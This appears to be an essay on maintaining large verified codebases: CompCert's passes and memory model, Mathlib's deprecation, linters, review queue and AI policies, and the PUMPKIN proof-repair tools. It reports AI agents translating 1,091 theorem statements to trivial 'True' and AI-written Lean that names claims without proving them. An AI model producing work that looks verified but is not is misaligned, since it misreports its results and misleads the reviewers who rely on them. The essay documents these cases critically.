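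Register allocation is a good example. Before this pass, a program can use any number of temporary variables. A processor has only a few registers, so the pass must assign each temporary to a register or to a slower slot in memory. If the program needs the values of two temporaries at the same time, the temporaries interfere and cannot share a register or slot. The pass builds a graph with an edge between each interfering pair. It then looks for a way to give each temporary a colour, which stands for a register or slot, so that no edge joins two temporaries of the same colour.

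Finding a good colouring is hard, so CompCert used a known heuristic, written in unproved OCaml code, and then checked the result, which is easy. Suppose a program reads x, reads y, then adds them. If a bug put both in the same register, reading y would overwrite x. The checker would find the same colour at both ends of the edge between x and y, and stop the compilation.

The correctness proof covers every colouring that passes the check, however the heuristic found it. A programmer can therefore rewrite the heuristic completely without re-proving anything. CompCert 2.0 introduced a new allocator in 2013, and a proved validator now compares the program being compiled before and after the whole pass. Extending the check like this requires a new proof because the validator changes. When Wang and colleagues moved CompCert to Lean, they replaced the allocator with one that chooses different registers,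 and its algorithm needed no proof.

The disadvantage is that a bug in the unproved component can stop a user's program from compiling. This happened in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which an AI agent tried to improve the compiler. When compiling SQLite, a widely used database, one of the agent's versions of the compiler rearranged blocks of code in a way that the validator for that step rejected.

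Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, recommend short proofs partly because they are easier to maintain. CompCert's inlining pass, which replaces a function call with the function's body, has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. Monniaux and Six warn that such long proofs can cause problems with each new Coq version, processor or internal change.

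One pass added to CompCert duplicates code. Its unproved part copies instructions and returns a map f from each copy to its original. A proved checker then confirms that each copy does the same as its original, and that if a copy p′ continues at s′, then f(p′) continues at f(s′). The same checker works for unrolling the first iteration of a loop and for moving a loop's test to the end, so neither optimisation needs a separate proof.

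### Changing the memory model

Neither validation nor the division into passes helps much when the meaning of the languages changes. CompCert's languages share a model of computer memory, and in March 2010 Leroy replaced it with a second version. The new model represents integers and floating-point numbers as concrete bytes and records access permissions for each byte. The commit, Leroy's *Merge of the newmem and newextcalls branches* (2010), added 10,378 lines and removed 6,210, across 76 files. Three new Rocq files with 4,891 lines replaced the old 2,887-line memory file, and the proofs of the passes had to follow:

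| Pass | What it does | Lines of proof added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cminor generation | Takes some local variables out of memory | 2,543 |
| Tail calls | Reuses the caller's stack space for a final call | 280 |
| RTL generation | Turns structured code into a control-flow graph | 132 |
| Register allocation | Assigns temporaries to registers | 23 |
| Branch tunnelling | Shortens jumps that lead to other jumps | 11 |

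The large differences make sense given what each pass does to memory. Register allocation doesn't change the program's memory, and its proof only requires the memory to be identical before and after the pass, so the details of the memory model hardly matter. Cminor generation changes which variables are in memory, so its proof has to relate two different memory layouts and depends on exactly how the model defines them.

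These are only line counts, and the same commit also changed how CompCert handles external calls and global definitions. Leroy put the total effort on CompCert at three person-years in 2009 and four in 2011. In between, CompCert gained the new memory model, an x86 port and a larger source language. The memory model therefore probably took less than a person-year, though this is a rough guess because both totals are rounded. That would be less effort than reply capabilities took for seL4.

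Later changes also affected several passes. CompCert's *Release 3.0* (2017) added 64-bit pointers alongside the original 32-bit ones, but the release notes give no figure for the work. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a more recent change. Framatome uses CompCert to compile safety software for nuclear power plants. This software copies many small data structures, and CompCert did so inefficiently. Berard and Kreckel wrote an unproved component that merges neighbouring copies and extended an existing checker to validate the result. They also had to change parts of the memory model and the definition of a memory copy. With these changes, a proved pass expands the copies into simpler instructions, replacing the unproved OCaml code that did this before.

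Sometimes the semantics has to change because it was wrong. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) lists two errors in the formal descriptions of processors, one about a PowerPC register and one about an x86 flag. The compiler generated correct code in both cases, but it "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

### Forks and variants

Framatome's improvements are part of Chamois CompCert, a fork from Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble. According to Verimag's *The Chamois CompCert Compiler*, the fork's other additions include moving repeated computations out of loops, reordering instructions for speed, and support for Kalray's processors. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes adding two security features and an optimisation to CompCert. All three change the memory layout, so their proofs must relate different layouts, as the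 proof of Cminor generation does.

A fork's maintainers also have to merge changes from the main version, any of which may break the fork's own proofs. Chamois has stayed close to the main version. *The CompCert verified compiler* (Chamois CompCert, 2026) shows that the July 2026 version of its ARM compiler builds on CompCert 3.16, one release behind.

Other research groups have changed the theorem itself, so that it covers program modules compiled separately or C code combined with handwritten assembly. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) compares four of these compositional variants, which build on CompCert 2.1, 3.5, 3.10 and 3.11 (the newest, from 2022). In the variant that the paper introduces, the front-end proof has 5,539 lines, only 57 more than in CompCert 3.11, but it also relies on 3,094 lines of new proof automation. The published figures for these extensions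 are only line counts, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much effort it takes to build an extension or keep it up to date.

### AI agents and CompCert

In earlier tests on CompCert, AI systems mostly tried to re-prove existing theorems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists scores of 19.4% for a 2020 system on 501 theorems and 48.3% for a 2024 system on 118 of those theorems. Agents now take on much larger jobs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code proved the correctness of a whole pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. The human researchers wrote no Rocq proofs.

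Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean over about six weeks in August and September 2026. One expert supervised the work, and only three of that person's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The translation has 391,963 lines of Lean and proves all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list.

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first, and other agents compared these with the Rocq originals before the main work on the proofs began. In the first review, they found that 1,091 statements had become `True`, which has a trivial proof. The build had reported no problem because its main file imported none of the translated modules. Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements used about 59% of the project's 83.5 billion recorded tokens, more than twice as many as writing the proofs.

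No theorem connects the Lean version to the Rocq version. To compare them, Wang and colleagues compiled more than 18,000 programs with both, and found identical intermediate code after each of the nine stages they checked. But such tests cannot show that the Lean semantics of C is right. If it wrongly classified some valid programs as going wrong, the theorem would not cover those programs, and the test results would stay the same. The project relied on review to catch such errors, but the review was incomplete. In the last review round on the list of obligations, 25 of the 166 units lacked an accepted result, and the expert decided to go ahead after some repairs and a targeted recheck.

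Wang and colleagues then tested whether an agent could extend the compiler. They gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours with each version to make compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. In Lean it added three optimisations with new proofs, and 29 small test programs ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert. In Rocq it only adjusted existing optimisations, and the programs ran in 2.3% less time. The improved Lean compiler takes about twice as long to compile a program as the original. They ran the experiment only once per version, so the difference may come from the proof assistant, the model's familiarity with it, the organisation of the code or chance.

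Two of the new optimisations, loop unrolling and path splitting, share one proof that works for any choice of which code to copy, so later changes to that choice need no new proof. This design is much like Monniaux and Six's. However, the Lean version is now effectively another fork. Its maintainers will have to bring in changes from later CompCert releases and keep up with new versions of Lean, and the six weeks did not include either task.

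## Mathlib: how a human-reviewed library handles constant change

A change to one pass of CompCert rarely affects the others, because the languages between the passes stay fixed. The parts of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, depend on each other much more. Algebra, geometry and analysis all use the same definition of a ring, so someone who improves that definition may break proofs in all three. AI-written Lean libraries generally import Mathlib, so changes to Mathlib affect them too.

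Mathlib began in 2017 and had 140,000 lines in 2020. By October 2025 it had about 2 million, according to Michael Rothgang's talk *Growing mathlib* (2025). *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2,358,000 lines, about 17 times the 2020 figure, and 254,173 declarations, which are the theorems, definitions and similar items that an author wrote. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gives 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions for August 2026. That total is higher because it includes many items that Lean generates automatically. By then 770 people had contributed.

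### One library that builds as a whole

Mathlib is deliberately a single library. Its maintainers want all its parts to be compatible because any part of mathematics may be useful in combination with any other. Kevin Buzzard gave an example of incompatibility in *Is a monolithic mathlib sustainable?*, a discussion that Nuccio (2021) started on the Lean community's chat site. When Isabelle users formalised schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, they needed a new definition of a ring and ignored the old one. Isabelle's existing theory of modules uses the old definition, so nobody can use it with the new rings.

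The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires everything in the main version to compile without errors and without `sorry`. Contributors submit each change as a pull request on GitHub. Once a maintainer approves it, a program called bors builds the library with the change and merges it only if the build succeeds. Someone who changes a definition therefore has to repair every proof in Mathlib that the change breaks, even in areas they know nothing about. Projects outside Mathlib don't get these repairs, and their maintainers find out what has broken when they next update to a newer version of Mathlib.

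Maintainers also ask for theorems in a very general form. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, for example, because a vector space is a special case of a module. In *Mission of mathlib* (2024), Dvořák, a contributor, objected that this holds up useful work. A pull request on the singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, was then at the top of the review queue. Dvořák argued that maintainers would already have merged it without the demand for full generality, and that anyone who needed the result now had to build it again. Buzzard replied that getting it wrong the first time makes more work later. This is partly an argument about breakage, because a definition that starts out general doesn't need generalising after thousands of proofs depend on it, though the people who benefit later are often not the ones who have to wait.

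### Renaming without breaking

Mathlib keeps the old name of a renamed lemma working for some months by means of an alias. Someone who renames `twice_add` to `twice_distrib` writes:

```lean
theorem twice_distrib (m n : Nat) : twice (m + n) = twice m + twice n := by
  unfold twice
  omega

@[deprecated (since := "2026-09-01")]
alias twice_add := twice_distrib
```

Lean's warning to anyone who still uses `twice_add` gives the new name, and a prototype tool can make the replacements automatically.

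Renamed files need a different approach because Lean reads a file's imports before it can issue such a warning, so a missing file would stop the build at once. Baanen and colleagues explain that Mathlib keeps a file under the old name, which triggers a warning with the suggested replacement imports.

Adding aliases is easy for one lemma but tedious for hundreds. In the discussion that Dvořák started, Sébastien Gouëzel described a search-and-replace that changed `op_norm` to `opNorm` in lemma names across 568 lines. Gouëzel would rather have dropped the change than write every alias by hand, and asked whether the deprecation policy was now harming the library. Several contributors answered that the rename should go ahead anyway. Damiano Testa then added the aliases, and another contributor merged the change two days after Gouëzel raised it. Mathlib now has a script by Testa that adds aliases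 automatically.

An alias only works if the old and new names are interchangeable. It can't help when a theorem keeps its name but gets a different statement, or when a definition needs new arguments.

### Linters

A linter is a program that checks source text for patterns that the project wants to avoid. In 2025 Mathlib defined 26 linters that run while someone is writing, and used others from the libraries it depends on. Some enforce layout or naming, which leaves reviewers free to think about the mathematics. Others address specific causes of breakage:

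| Linter | What it flags | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `flexible` | A rigid tactic such as `rw` after a flexible one such as `simp` | Proofs that break when someone adds a `simp` lemma |
| `multiGoal` | Several open goals without a marker showing which one the next lines prove | One failed step disrupting the rest of the proof |
| `missingEnd` | A section that nobody closed | Extra assumptions in later theorems |
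| `setOption` | A higher time limit for a whole file | Slow proofs that nobody investigates |
| `directoryDependency` | An unintended import from another area | Unnecessary rebuilding after a change |

The `flexible` linter makes an exception for tactics like `ring`, which accept many kinds of goal but return results in a predictable form.

A few linters also help catch statements that don't mean what their author intended. One reports assumptions that a proof never uses, which often means the theorem holds more generally. A prototype flags subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, unless the proof has a suitable positivity assumption. These checks recognise only particular patterns, so someone still has to read a definition to judge whether it is the right one.

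### The port from Lean 3 to Lean 4

Mathlib's largest upgrade was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, a different language that can't read Lean 3 files. Mario Carneiro wrote a program called mathport that translated as much of the old code as it could, and a small group rewrote the common tactics. In late 2022 the community began working through the translated files. According to Baanen and colleagues, the community ported about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day.

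Ullrich reports in *Scaling Lean to the next Millions of Lines of Proofs* that the new version cut the time to build the library on one 32-thread machine from 48 minutes to 21.

To keep up that pace, the porters used workarounds where a faithful translation didn't work, and described each problem in a comment, called a porting note, so it could be dealt with later. By the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000 of these notes. Pietro Monticone sorted them in early 2024, and in the first quarter of 2025 three maintainers dealt with more than two thirds of them. Many had become obsolete because Lean 4 had gained the missing features. About 1,500 notes remained in the summer of 2025, two years after the port.

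Some leftovers from Lean 3 were harder to remove than a comment. Lean 3 built its numerals from two functions, `bit0` and `bit1`, which take n to 2n and 2n + 1. Lean 4 doesn't need them. When Johan Commelin tried to delete them in July 2024, his pull request failed its checks because many lemmas were no longer suitable for `simp`.

AI agents could probably do much of a port like this today, as the translation of CompCert from Rocq to Lean suggests. They would also have to decide when to accept a workaround, and someone would have to track those decisions.

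Mathlib now avoids such large jumps between versions. A separate branch follows Lean's nightly builds, so maintainers see most breakage before the monthly release. If they have to use an unsatisfactory workaround, they mark it with an adaptation note. If there is no simple solution, they can restore the old behaviour with a compatibility flag and make the change later.

### Counting technical debt

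Every week a script counts these notes, flags and other known shortcuts, and posts the totals on the chat site. The early reports in github mathlib4 bot (2024), in *Technical Debt Counters*, include these figures:

| Item | What it marks | 10 June 2024 | 8 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting notes | Workarounds from the port | 7,371 | 6,853 |
| Compatibility flags | Old Lean behaviour switched back on | 51 | 10 |
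| Adaptation notes | Workarounds for newer Lean versions | 77 | 137 |
| `erw` | Rewrites that look inside definitions to find a match | 1,930 | 1,939 |
| Files using `autoImplicit` | Files where Lean treats some undeclared names as new variables | 151 | 102 |

Each item can cause trouble later. A proof that uses `erw` may break when someone changes the body of a definition, even if every lemma about it stays the same. With `autoImplicit`, a typo in a statement can become a new variable instead of an error.

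Publishing the counts seems to have encouraged people to reduce them. Kim Morrison removed about three quarters of the compatibility flags in one pull request, and Michael Rothgang and others removed `autoImplicit` directory by directory. The number of `erw` calls hardly changed in those weeks, perhaps because replacing each one requires a new argument. The count of adaptation notes rose, mostly because the first count had missed notes written in another format.

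The counts also need interpretation. Yaël Dillies pointed out that one of them, the number of exceptions to a linter about `simp` lemmas, partly measured a fault in the linter. Editing the lemmas to reduce that number would have made the library worse. Baanen and colleagues also mention that people tend to work on the debt that has a counter and neglect the rest. The community therefore also keeps a list of problems that are hard to count, such as top-level directories that no longer make sense.

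### Build times and the FunLike redesign

A server benchmarks every change to Mathlib's main version so that slowdowns don't go unnoticed as the library grows. It mostly counts processor instructions, which vary less than running time. A bot reports any notable measurement that has moved by 5% or more, so maintainers can look for the cause while the change is recent.

Ullrich found in 2023 that 45% of Mathlib's build time went to searching for type class instances. A type class describes a structure, such as a monoid, which is a set with an associative multiplication and a unit. An instance records that a particular type has that structure.

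The FunLike redesign made this search faster. A monoid homomorphism is a function f between monoids with f(xy) = f(x)f(y) and f(1) = 1. Mathlib stores it as a package containing the function and proofs of these equations. The class `FunLike` lets people write `f x` as if the package were the function. Another class, `MonoidHomClass`, covers all types of map that preserve multiplication and 1, so one theorem can apply to monoid homomorphisms, ring homomorphisms and others.

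`MonoidHomClass` used to extend `FunLike`, so Lean could obtain a `FunLike` instance from any `MonoidHomClass` instance. Whenever Lean checked whether something could be treated as a function, it therefore tried `MonoidHomClass` and all the similar classes. Trying `MonoidHomClass` meant checking whether the types involved were monoids, which started another search through the algebraic structures. This was particularly wasteful when no `FunLike` instance existed, because the search fails only after Lean has tried every route.

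Anne Baanen's redesign made `FunLike` a separate assumption. In a theorem about such maps, the change looks like this:

```lean
[MonoidHomClass F M N]                   -- before
[FunLike F M N] [MonoidHomClass F M N]   -- after
```

`MonoidHomClass` now requires a `FunLike` instance instead of providing one, so Lean no longer tries the class when searching for a `FunLike` instance. According to Baanen and colleagues, instance search became 33% faster, and the whole build needed 19% fewer instructions. The drawback is that each theorem using the class must list more assumptions.

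Yuyang Zhao later applied a similar idea to ordered algebra. Giving each combination of m algebraic structures and n kinds of order its own class requires up to m × n classes, while keeping structures and orders separate and adding a condition that they are compatible requires only about m + n. The change reduced instance search time by 20% and total build time by 6%.

Changes like these improve the library but create work for its users. In February 2024 the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir reported in Dvořák's discussion that `DFunLike` seemed to have replaced `FunLike`. Chambert-Loir had made the substitution without being sure it was right, and asked whether the old name could have stayed for a while with a deprecation warning.

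### Who reviews the changes, and how long they wait

Anyone may review a pull request. Experienced community members with the title of reviewer can recommend it for merging, and a maintainer makes the final decision. Reviewers recommend about one in three of the pull requests that are eventually merged. Many reviewers and maintainers are volunteers, and most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties.

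The number of maintainers has not kept up with the library's growth. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) listed 28 maintainers in January 2025, and Rothgang listed 28 again in August 2026. In the last ten months of that period alone, the number of theorems rose from 230,000 to 285,000.

Mathlib's reviews have been subject to delays since at least 2022. Commelin (2022) announced a "queue crisis" in *PSA* that July, and the maintainers began to label pull requests by topic soon afterwards. In December 2024, a contributor who asked about a week's silence in *mathlib PR etiquette* (Ilin, 2024) learned that reviews take weeks or months. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, but many were waiting for their authors or for other pull requests. The Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that helps the maintainers with problems of scale, puts the review backlog at about 300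 in its *Roadmap*. It calls the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth, and aims to answer 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026. When it set this target, the median wait was around two weeks, and some cases took much longer. In May 2026, the Lean community's *Maintainers page* listed a pull request on the Erdős–Stone theorem, a result about graphs, that had spent 69 days in review.

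The delays also slow maintenance. In June 2024 Morrison and Rothgang each wrote a pull request to remove many of the same outdated settings. Rothgang's had already waited two weeks, but Morrison hadn't seen it because Morrison had given up looking at the "impossibly long" queue.

Several tools now help people find what needs attention. GitHub shows when someone last updated a pull request, but a passing comment resets that date. Rothgang and Commelin built a dashboard that adds up the time each pull request has spent waiting for review. Other software suggests reviewers by subject and posts a summary of renamed lemmas, changed imports and new technical debt. In *Starting a triage team*, Rothgang (2025) also asked for volunteers to take turns moving neglected pull requests along.

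### AI-written contributions

AI makes it much easier to write a pull request, but someone still has to review it. In a September 2025 policy proposal, Rothgang (2025) suggested requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI, because people and AI systems make different mistakes and a reviewer should know which kind to look for. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa replied that only the quality of the code matters, since everyone will soon use AI. Niels Voss wanted disclosed AI use to be treated carefully, because contributors would have a reason to lie if reviewers held it against them. Artie Khovanov wanted disclosure because of the risk of hidden technical debt.

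Contributors must now disclose which AI tools they used and how, and must understand and vouch for all the code. The Lean community's guide says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". It also calls pull requests from people unwilling to learn Lean counterproductive, because reviewing them takes more effort than the result is worth. In August 2026, Rothgang still considered AI-generated code not good enough. By then the community had also banned AI-written comments and introduced a label for AI-generated pull requests, and it was discussing further changes. One problem was that some contributors used AI to answer reviewers' comments, so a reviewer who hoped to teach a newcomer might be talking to a language model.

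A case from February 2026 shows what reviewers were dealing with. Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, presented about 28,800 lines of Lean that a group of AI agents had written, and offered to turn any useful parts into small pull requests. David Loeffler, who looked through the list, found that many results were already in Mathlib. Others had no proof. The code contained definitions of this kind:

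```lean
def TwiceAdd : Prop :=
  ∀ m n : Nat, twice (m + n) = twice m + twice n
```

This names the claim that doubling respects addition, but doesn't prove it. Lean would accept the definition even if the claim were false. Another definition in Paris's code was named after an identity about Fejér kernels, but its content was just `True`. Paris answered that the project also had 981 proved theorems and lemmas, and that the unproved statements were deliberate starting points for later work. Commelin replied, in a personal capacity, that such code is too easy to produce for reviewers to spend time on it. AI output looks polished whether or not it is useful, so other projects should first test it in practice outside Mathlib.

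It is hard to say how much AI has lengthened the queue. The blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* (thequantummilkman) links the growing number of open pull requests partly to AI tools, but its author couldn't find statistics. Moderators also remove some low-quality AI posts from the chat site before most people see them. The queue was already in crisis in 2022, so AI can't be the only cause.

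AI might also help with reviewing. *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026) presented a tool for this in February 2026. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested how well models judge contributions, using 15,895 versions of pull requests that all passed the build checks. Mathlib had accepted 11,409 of these, and the other 4,486 were later revised or never merged. On a balanced sample of 1,000, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 recognised 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, because it approved almost everything.

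Newer models may do better, and the test is stricter than real reviewing in one respect. It counts a version as not ready if its author later revised it at all, so some of the supposed mistakes may concern code that needed only a small change. Still, an agent that approves nearly every proof that compiles can't do a human reviewer's job, which is to check what the build doesn't.

Some maintainers would rather keep AI-written mathematics in separate libraries such as Tau Ceti, which builds on Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino found that the AI-written libraries they studied had longer proofs and more declarations that other files can't use. But Mathlib's users need material that its contributors haven't had time to write. Buzzard made this point about elliptic curves in *sloplib* (2026), while noting that most maintainers seemed horrified at the idea of letting AI write Mathlib.

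### Whether one library can keep growing

In the 2021 discussion, Commelin doubted that mathlib could grow to 100 times its size at the time and remain a single library. One of the main advantages of a single library is that people can reorganise large parts of it together. Commelin couldn't see how anyone would change a basic definition, such as that of a commutative group, at that size. If the foundations had to stay fixed anyway, they might as well be a separate package.

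Build times were another concern. Baanen found that they had grown roughly as the 2.3rd power of the library's size, measured in lines. At that rate, a library twice as large takes about five times as long to build, and one 100 times as large takes about 40,000 times as long. Baanen cautioned that delays on the build service might explain part of the trend.

Carneiro replied that a huge body of code is hard to manage whether it is kept in one place or several, and that splitting it helps only if the pieces are loosely connected, which the parts of mathematics are not. He saw no fixed upper limit on size as long as people put enough work into the infrastructure, since Google keeps billions of lines in one repository. Rob Lewis added that the community had been asking how long a single repository could last since 2018, when Mathlib was a tenth of the size, but he admitted that this didn't prove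 Mathlib would keep scaling.

So far the library has remained manageable. The port more than halved the build time, and the FunLike redesign showed that a far-reaching change was still possible after Mathlib had passed a million lines. Ullrich also proposed that Lean rebuild a file only when a change affects what that file can access. Lean would then no longer have to recheck everything that depends on a theorem when only the theorem's proof changes. This would make a much larger library practical to build, although Baanen and colleagues expected adopting such a system to take a lot of deliberate redesign.

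Faster builds don't give reviewers more time. Rothgang told a workshop in August 2026 that "Mathlib can only grow if its reviewer base grows" and invited the audience to a training camp for reviewers near Bonn in January 2027.

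## PUMPKIN Pi: repairing proofs by transforming the old ones

When someone changes a definition in Mathlib, many of the broken proofs need similar repairs. The computer scientist Talia Ringer has built tools for Rocq that compute such repairs. Ringer's doctoral thesis, *Proof Repair* (2021), points out that ordinary proof automation searches for each proof from scratch, even when a proof of almost the same statement already exists. A repair tool also uses the old proof and the difference between the old and new definitions. Galois's essay gives a similar reason for optimism: searching near a correct proof should be much easier than finding one from scratch.

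Ringer's first tool, PUMPKIN PATCH (2018), extracts a reusable patch from one manual repair. Its successor, PUMPKIN Pi, uses a description of how the old and new types correspond to rewrite the old proofs for the new type, without needing an example repair.

### How Rocq users deal with broken proofs

To find out what such tools would have to handle, Ringer and Alex Sanchez-Stern built REPLica, a plugin that records what a user sends to Rocq. They collected a month of data from eight intermediate and expert users.

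Many of the changes were repetitive. One expert changed three assumptions of a lemma by wrapping two arguments in `Val`, and then made similar edits to 10 other definitions and lemmas. Five lemmas broke, and the expert left four of them unproved.

When users fixed a broken proof, they changed something above it, such as a specification, 75% of the time. This is often right while a project is still being developed, because the failed proof may have exposed a mistake in the specification. In a finished library, the same habit could cause specifications to drift.

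### PUMPKIN PATCH: one repair as an example

Suppose a library has a theorem `old`, which says that if n ≤ m and m ≤ p, then n ≤ p + 1. Someone replaces it with a stronger theorem, `new`, which concludes that n ≤ p. Any proof that used `old` to get n ≤ p + 1 now fails. The command `Patch Proof old new as patch` produces the missing step as follows:

1. The tool compares the two statements. The patch has to lead from the new conclusion to the old one, so its goal is n ≤ p → n ≤ p + 1.
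2. It compares the two proof terms, which both use induction on m ≤ p. In the base case p equals m. There the new term is just the assumption n ≤ m, while the old term applies a library lemma to that assumption to get n ≤ m + 1. The difference is a function from n ≤ m to n ≤ m + 1.
3. It generalises this function from m to any number, and then applies it to p. The result has the type the tool was looking for.

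The broken proofs can now use `apply patch` followed by `apply new`. The proof scripts of `old` and `new` are identical, and only the terms that Rocq builds from them differ, so comparing the scripts would not have helped.

Ringer wrote 50 pairs of small proofs to test the tool, and it found patches for 33 of them, the slowest in 48 milliseconds. Ringer also replayed three changes from real projects. One was a commit to CompCert, which represents a machine integer as a whole number together with a proof that it is in range. The commit changed the range condition from 0 ≤ z < modulus to −1 < z < modulus. Both conditions allow the same whole numbers, but the change broke proofs. Ringer repaired one by hand, and the tool extracted from that repair the fact that the new condition implies the old. Once this fact was among the hints that Rocq tries automatically, the old script of another broken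 proof worked again.

Another replayed change rewrote the definition of divisibility in Rocq's standard library from p · r = q to q = r · p, which broke 46 proofs. A patch from one repair fixed another of the broken proofs, but the thesis doesn't report how many of the 46 it would have fixed. The prototype can't handle changes that add, remove or reorder assumptions, and it does little to apply the patches it finds.

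### PUMPKIN Pi: two lists in a different order

Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, introduce PUMPKIN Pi with a change that seems trivial. Rocq defines a type by its constructors, the ways of building a value. A list is either empty (`nil`) or an element in front of another list (`cons`), and someone swaps the two lines:

```coq
(* old *)                          (* new *)
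Inductive list (T : Type) :=       Inductive list (T : Type) :=
| nil : list T                     | cons : T -> list T -> list T
| cons : T -> list T -> list T.    | nil : list T.
```

The two types are equivalent, which means that there are functions f from old lists to new ones and g from new lists to old ones such that

g(f(x)) = x for every old list x, and f(g(y)) = y for every new list y.

Here f turns the old `nil` into the new `nil`, and `cons t l` into `cons t (f l)`. The function g does the reverse. The first equation follows by induction. It holds for `nil`, and if it holds for l, then g(f(cons t l)) = cons t (g(f(l))) = cons t l. The same argument proves the second equation. For this kind of change, PUMPKIN Pi finds the functions and proofs by itself.

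PUMPKIN Pi rewrites each term so that it no longer mentions the old type. The library can then delete that type, which it could never do if maintainers reused an old theorem by converting every list with g, applying the theorem and converting the result back.

Take the function that appends a list m to a list l. Leaving out the types, the rewriting goes like this:

```text
1. old term               Elim(l)    { m,  (t, r) ↦ Constr 1 (t, r) }
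2. common form, old type  DepElim(l) { m,  (t, r) ↦ DepConstr 1 (t, r) }
3. common form, new type  DepElim(l) { m,  (t, r) ↦ DepConstr 1 (t, r) }
4. new term               Elim(l)    { (t, r) ↦ Constr 0 (t, r),  m }
```

`Elim(l)` stands for recursion over l, with one case per constructor, in order. If l is empty, the result is m. If l starts with t, and r is the result for the rest of l, the result is t in front of r. Constructors are numbered from 0, so `Constr 1` is `cons` in the old type and `nil` in the new one.

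`DepConstr` and `DepElim` hide this difference. For both types, `DepConstr 0` is the empty list and `DepConstr 1` puts an element in front. `DepElim` takes its cases in the same order. These definitions are the main part of what Ringer and colleagues call a configuration. Once a term is in this common form, the tool only has to replace the old type with the new one (step 3) and unfold the definitions (step 4). The same method works for proofs, because a proof by induction is also a term built with `Elim`.

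### Getting a readable script back

People maintain scripts, not terms, so PUMPKIN Pi translates the repaired term back into tactics. One theorem in the standard library says that reversing `x ++ y` gives the reverse of `y` followed by the reverse of `x`. For an empty `x`, this part of the old script does the work:

```coq
induction y as [| a l IHl].
- simpl. auto.                       (* y is empty *)
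- simpl. rewrite app_nil_r; auto.    (* y has a first element *)
```

PUMPKIN Pi suggests this replacement:

```coq
intro y0. induction y0 as [a l H|].
+ simpl. rewrite app_nil_r. auto.    (* y0 has a first element *)
+ auto.                              (* y0 is empty *)
```

The translation follows the structure of the term. A function becomes `intro`, recursion becomes `induction`, replacing one side of an equation with the other becomes `rewrite`, and an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing becomes `auto`. A second pass tidies the result and can reuse tactics from the old script if the user supplies them as hints.

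The suggested script doesn't always work. For example, Rocq sometimes fails to infer exactly what an `induction` is supposed to prove. The user can then edit the script or use the repaired term directly, since Rocq's kernel checks it like any other term.

### When the structure changes too

Rocq has two standard types of natural numbers. In `nat`, a number is either 0 or the successor of another number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of 0. The type `N` stores numbers in binary. The two types are equivalent, but replacing one with the other is harder than swapping constructors.

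With `nat`, Rocq can compute that (n + 1) + m is the same as (n + m) + 1, so proofs use this fact without an explicit step. If addition on `N` uses the same recursion, the equation is still true, but proofs have to apply a lemma to use it. The configuration therefore has another component, `Iota`, which supplies the explicit rewriting steps that proofs about the new type need. Ringer and colleagues had to mark by hand where the old proofs relied on such computations.

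The repaired addition also counts up one at a time, which loses the speed advantage of binary numbers. Ringer and colleagues proved that this addition gives the same results as the library's fast addition, then moved the theorems to the fast version.

### Eight case studies

The case studies give a mixed picture of how much time the tool saves:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists to vectors, whose type records their length | Took hours for proofs the team had found too hard to write by hand |
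| Vectors of some length to vectors of a particular length | Took hours, after days of struggling by hand |
| Unnamed tuples to records with named fields | Time spent learning the tool, with later savings |
| Reordering the constructors of a small programming language | Repaired everything, but the old scripts would have worked too |
| Adding a constructor to that language | Saved no time and produced inefficient functions |
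| Replacing two constructors with one that takes a true/false value | Saved minutes |
| Swapping two assumptions | Saved no time |
| Unary to binary numbers | Took about as long as repair by hand |

The tool helped most with vectors, where the types make proofs hard to write by hand, although the suggested scripts still needed editing.

The records example came from an engineer at Galois who was verifying an implementation of the TLS handshake, which sets up secure internet connections. The company's own verification tool sometimes couldn't finish a proof, so Galois translated its programs and specifications into Rocq, where people could finish the proofs. The translations were hard to read, so the engineer used PUMPKIN Pi to turn them into readable definitions, wrote proofs about those, and converted the proofs back. This worked on a code base with tens of thousands of lines, after the team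 added caching because the engineer rarely wanted to wait more than ten seconds. However, the engineer was using the method to convert between two current versions, not to repair proofs after a change.

### Changes that are not equivalences

PUMPKIN Pi can sometimes handle a change that adds information. A user who adds a constructor to a type can describe the new type as equivalent to the old one plus a separate type for the new cases. The tool then carries over the old cases, and the user has to supply the new ones. Similarly, a user who moves from lists to vectors has to supply proofs about their lengths. The user can't avoid these proofs, but the tool separates them from the routine work.

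Many of the most laborious changes don't fit this approach, because the old and new versions aren't equivalent. CompCert's second memory model recorded permissions for each byte, so converting a memory state to the old model and back would lose those permissions. When seL4 gained reply capabilities, some of the old invariants became false, and no translation of their proofs could have helped. Mathlib's contributors often generalise a definition to cover more cases, so the new version isn't equivalent to the old one.

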